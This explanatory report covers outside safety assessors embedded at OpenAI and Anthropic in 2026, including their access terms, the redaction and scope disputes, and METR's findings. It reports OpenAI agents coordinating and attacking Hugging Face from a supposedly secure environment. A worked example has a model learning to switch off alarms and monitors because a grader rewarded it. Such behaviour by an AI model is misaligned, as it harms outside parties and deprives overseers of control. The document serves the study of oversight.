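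OpenAI also sometimes let outsiders review its methods. When it launched its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, the company finetuned a version to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few outside organisations had the equipment to repeat this, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's procedure and results instead. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

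Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. Contract excerpts that the company released list the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential information, so an assessor bound by those terms also needed permission to disclose them.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff.

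### From the Hugging Face attack to the September pledges

In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, published its Frontier Risk Report. Apollo Research cites the report to support its argument that many risks depend on a company's procedures.

Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and cooperating with one another beforehand. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), two outside evaluators investigated the attack, with the OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak as their technical contact.

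An investigation like this has to reconstruct past events, so it depends on logs and on staff who can explain them. Rerunning the model, as UK AISI did when it replayed its own incident, can show what the model tends to do but not what it did in July. METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had been observed doing (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

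That month the leaders of several frontier companies called for controlling the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that companies committed to giving outsiders "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Anthropic pledged this first and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September.

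OpenAI then published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one principle, the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense if an assessor finds a security hole that attackers could use. It is harder to justify for a finding about a past decision, which nobody can fix.

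Apollo Research proposed building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or refute. The proposal drew on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored the findings when deciding how to develop their models.

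### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic in October and November 2026. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers that section of the company's August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers took on the work before Anthropic announced its new terms for independent evaluators.

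Someone who reads only a company's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but can't tell what evidence the company left out.

METR had much more information for its next project, a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than it or anyone else has prepared for. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team worked on the study for 11 weeks between August and October. The team reviewed internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

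The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. An outsider who saw only the released models could have noticed the faster improvement, but would have struggled to tell whether it came from more chips or better research.

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the models' scores on some scale had been rising by 10 points a year and were now rising by 20, AI assistance would account for roughly 8 of the extra 10 points. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

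These figures are uncertain. Depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, the pace had risen by a factor of between 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, and 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the restriction to well-defined tasks.

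Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

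Two teams could therefore look at the same files and reach different conclusions, and the public could not tell which was right. New York's DNA software raised the same problem until the court made the code public.

METR's access produced a result that Anthropic had little reason to want. In the same project, METR saw a private version of the Risk Report and examined its section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning, and it was able to publish this despite the right to redact confidential details.

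### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced embedded assessments with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that makes tools for interpreting models' internal activity. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz quotes, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

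| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including what existing checks missed | Checkpoints, saved attempts from training and testing, and monitoring records, all from that run |
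| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | Problems in training runs and in the models' alignment | The models' internal activity |

OpenAI's general description of the programme also lists source code among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs.

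METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can also sample the model's saved attempts from training. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors, after METR stress-tested them in an earlier exercise.

Transluce will examine the tests rather than certify a model. Suppose OpenAI's grader finds deception in 20 of 2,000 test conversations, or 1 per cent. Transluce could read those 20 and a random 200 of the remaining 1,980. If all 20 were deceptive and the 200 contained three more deceptive conversations, the estimated total would be about 50, or 2.5 per cent. The estimate would be rough because it relies on only three extra cases, but it would show that the grader was missing many deceptive conversations.

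Transluce's staff have six weeks inside OpenAI, starting in early December. Both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled its terms. Apollo's team of six has four months.

Goodfire's project differs because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Debugging a training run is useful, but it isn't an audit unless Goodfire also checks a stated claim.

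### Staff, messages and publication

Assessors inside a company can ask employees what to look at, which may be the biggest advantage of being there. An auditor can't request a record without knowing that something like it exists. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Von Arx interprets the agreements as letting only two of the four assessors talk to employees and none of them read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

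Under a further rule, Apollo can publish a fact from those conversations only if it establishes the fact independently or obtains a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it, which OpenAI calls an attestation. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's summary of this rule. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week in September, Apollo could look for a week-long gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If those records were outside its scope, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited the conclusions.

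This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since an employee can be mistaken. It also gives the company a say over information it might not want to volunteer. An attestation is only as reliable as the company that signs it, though a false one would be on the record.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It considers an essential part of the agreement to be these "meta-transparency" rights, which let it describe the conditions and limits of its work. The contract terms OpenAI published a year earlier made such conditions confidential.

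The terms for Transluce are similar in some ways. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member beforehand, can request redactions, and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce can take disagreements with OpenAI to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

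Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction is severe because some of the worst risks arise while staff use models that the public has never seen. If a test missed deception only in an internal model, the public report would have to leave this out. The committee will get the complete version.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but the three dispute this. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz considers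 the programme worthwhile and the assessors credible, but agrees that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for comparing arrangements like these. The levels run from a time-limited audit of a system (AAL-1) to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors (AAL-4). OpenAI's pilots are much closer to AAL-1 than AAL-4, because they last weeks or months and the company chooses most of the material. Their findings can still be valuable, but they depend partly on trusting that OpenAI has handed over the right files.

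### Checking whether training rewarded subversion

Apollo Research will publish one report on what training rewarded and another on tests, internal use and whether subversive reasoning would be detectable. The first will examine the claim that training didn't reward subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Apollo considers this one of four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. Nobody could establish this claim by questioning the finished model. A large training run also contains too many attempts at tasks for anyone to read them all, so an assessor would have to choose which to read.

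Suppose a developer used 200,000 tasks in reinforcement learning. In most of them, such as mathematics problems, the model had nothing to subvert. The assessor searches the task descriptions and tool lists for tasks where the model could change its own permissions, delete logs, or switch off a monitor. The search finds 3,000 tasks. They share 40 graders, which one person could read in a few days.

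One grader covers 300 tasks in which the model repairs a faulty service. It awards full marks if the service then runs for ten minutes without an alarm. The model can earn them by fixing the fault or by turning off the alarm. An assessor can see from the grader's code that training could have rewarded turning off the alarm, but needs the model's saved attempts to find out whether it did.

In 4,800 attempts at these tasks, the model turned off the alarm 60 times. It received full marks in 54 of those 60 attempts (90 per cent), compared with 30 per cent of the other 4,740. Training therefore pushed the model towards turning off alarms on these tasks. After reading only a few hundred lines of code and a small set of attempts, the assessor can show that the developer's claim is false as stated.

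The records of training interventions show what happened next. For example, the developer may have noticed the problem in the third week and corrected the grader. The assessor can check the date of the correction against the saved attempts, and ask the engineers why they made the correction and whether they looked for the same mistake elsewhere.

To find out whether the mistake affected the model, the assessor compares checkpoints. In this example, the assessor gives 200 new tasks to a checkpoint from just before the first rewarded attempt, to one from just after the correction, and to the final model. Switching off a monitor would make each task easier.

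| Checkpoint | Tasks in which it switched off the monitor |
|---|---|
| Before the first rewarded attempt | 2 of 200 (1 per cent) |
| After the correction | 24 of 200 (12 per cent) |
| Final model | 22 of 200 (11 per cent) |

The rise from 1 to 12 per cent is much too large to be due to chance. The behaviour appeared during the weeks when the faulty grader was in use, and correcting the grader didn't remove it. Other parts of training also changed in those weeks, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the grader caused the rise. A better check would be to repeat that stretch of training from the earlier checkpoint with the corrected grader, then run the 200 tasks again. Apollo might be able to do something like this if the stretch were short, because OpenAI has said it will supply tools and computing power for independent testing.

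Later checkpoints may also recognise more tests as tests, so similar results from the first checkpoint to the last could hide a real change. This is one reason for assessors to read the attempts as well as test the checkpoints.

The search can also miss relevant tasks. A model might learn to deceive graders on ordinary mathematics problems and then deceive monitors too, much as GPT-4o finetuned on insecure code misbehaved in conversations about other subjects. The assessor should therefore read a random sample of the 197,000 tasks that the search did not select, along with their highest-scoring attempts. The search would also miss any tasks left off the list of 200,000.

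OpenAI's published list for the first stage of Apollo's work covers many of these materials, including checkpoints, training data and intervention records, but doesn't explicitly mention graders. Without access to the graders, Apollo could see that an attempt had scored well but might have to guess why.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo said publicly that the access was narrower than it had expected. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote in a post that OpenAI had taken the whole assessment to mean only "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He also said OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its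 Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both.

Meinke describes the whole assessment, while Chen refers only to "initial access". They disagree about whether the narrow scope is a first step or all that Apollo will get. OpenAI's November announcement partly supports Apollo, because OpenAI promised selected "models" and "checkpoints", both plural, even for the first stage. But "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI, so the announcement doesn't establish how much Apollo was entitled to see.

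Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess the claims in Apollo's assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell below its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Assessing only part of one model's training is sometimes enough. METR's first assessment at OpenAI also concerns a single training run, which is enough because METR has been asked about that run. Apollo's four claims are much broader. For example, to check that models never attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo needs records of that use, which the files from one stage of training wouldn't contain.

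Even for the claim about training, a narrow inspection would leave most of the doubt in place. Suppose a model goes through eight stages of training and an assessor starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that exactly one of them, equally likely to be any of the eight, rewarded subversion. If the assessor inspects one stage perfectly and finds nothing, the suspicion falls only to

0.20 × 7/8 / (0.20 × 7/8 + 0.80) = 18 per cent

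If the assessor inspects seven stages and finds nothing, the figure falls to 3 per cent. In either case, finding one rewarded attempt at subversion would be enough to refute the claim.

The outcome matters beyond this pilot because, according to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has offered outside assessors such as Apollo as an alternative. As of 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating. None of the four assessors had reported results from the November agreements, so METR's work at Anthropic remained the main published evidence of what outsiders can learn inside a frontier developer.
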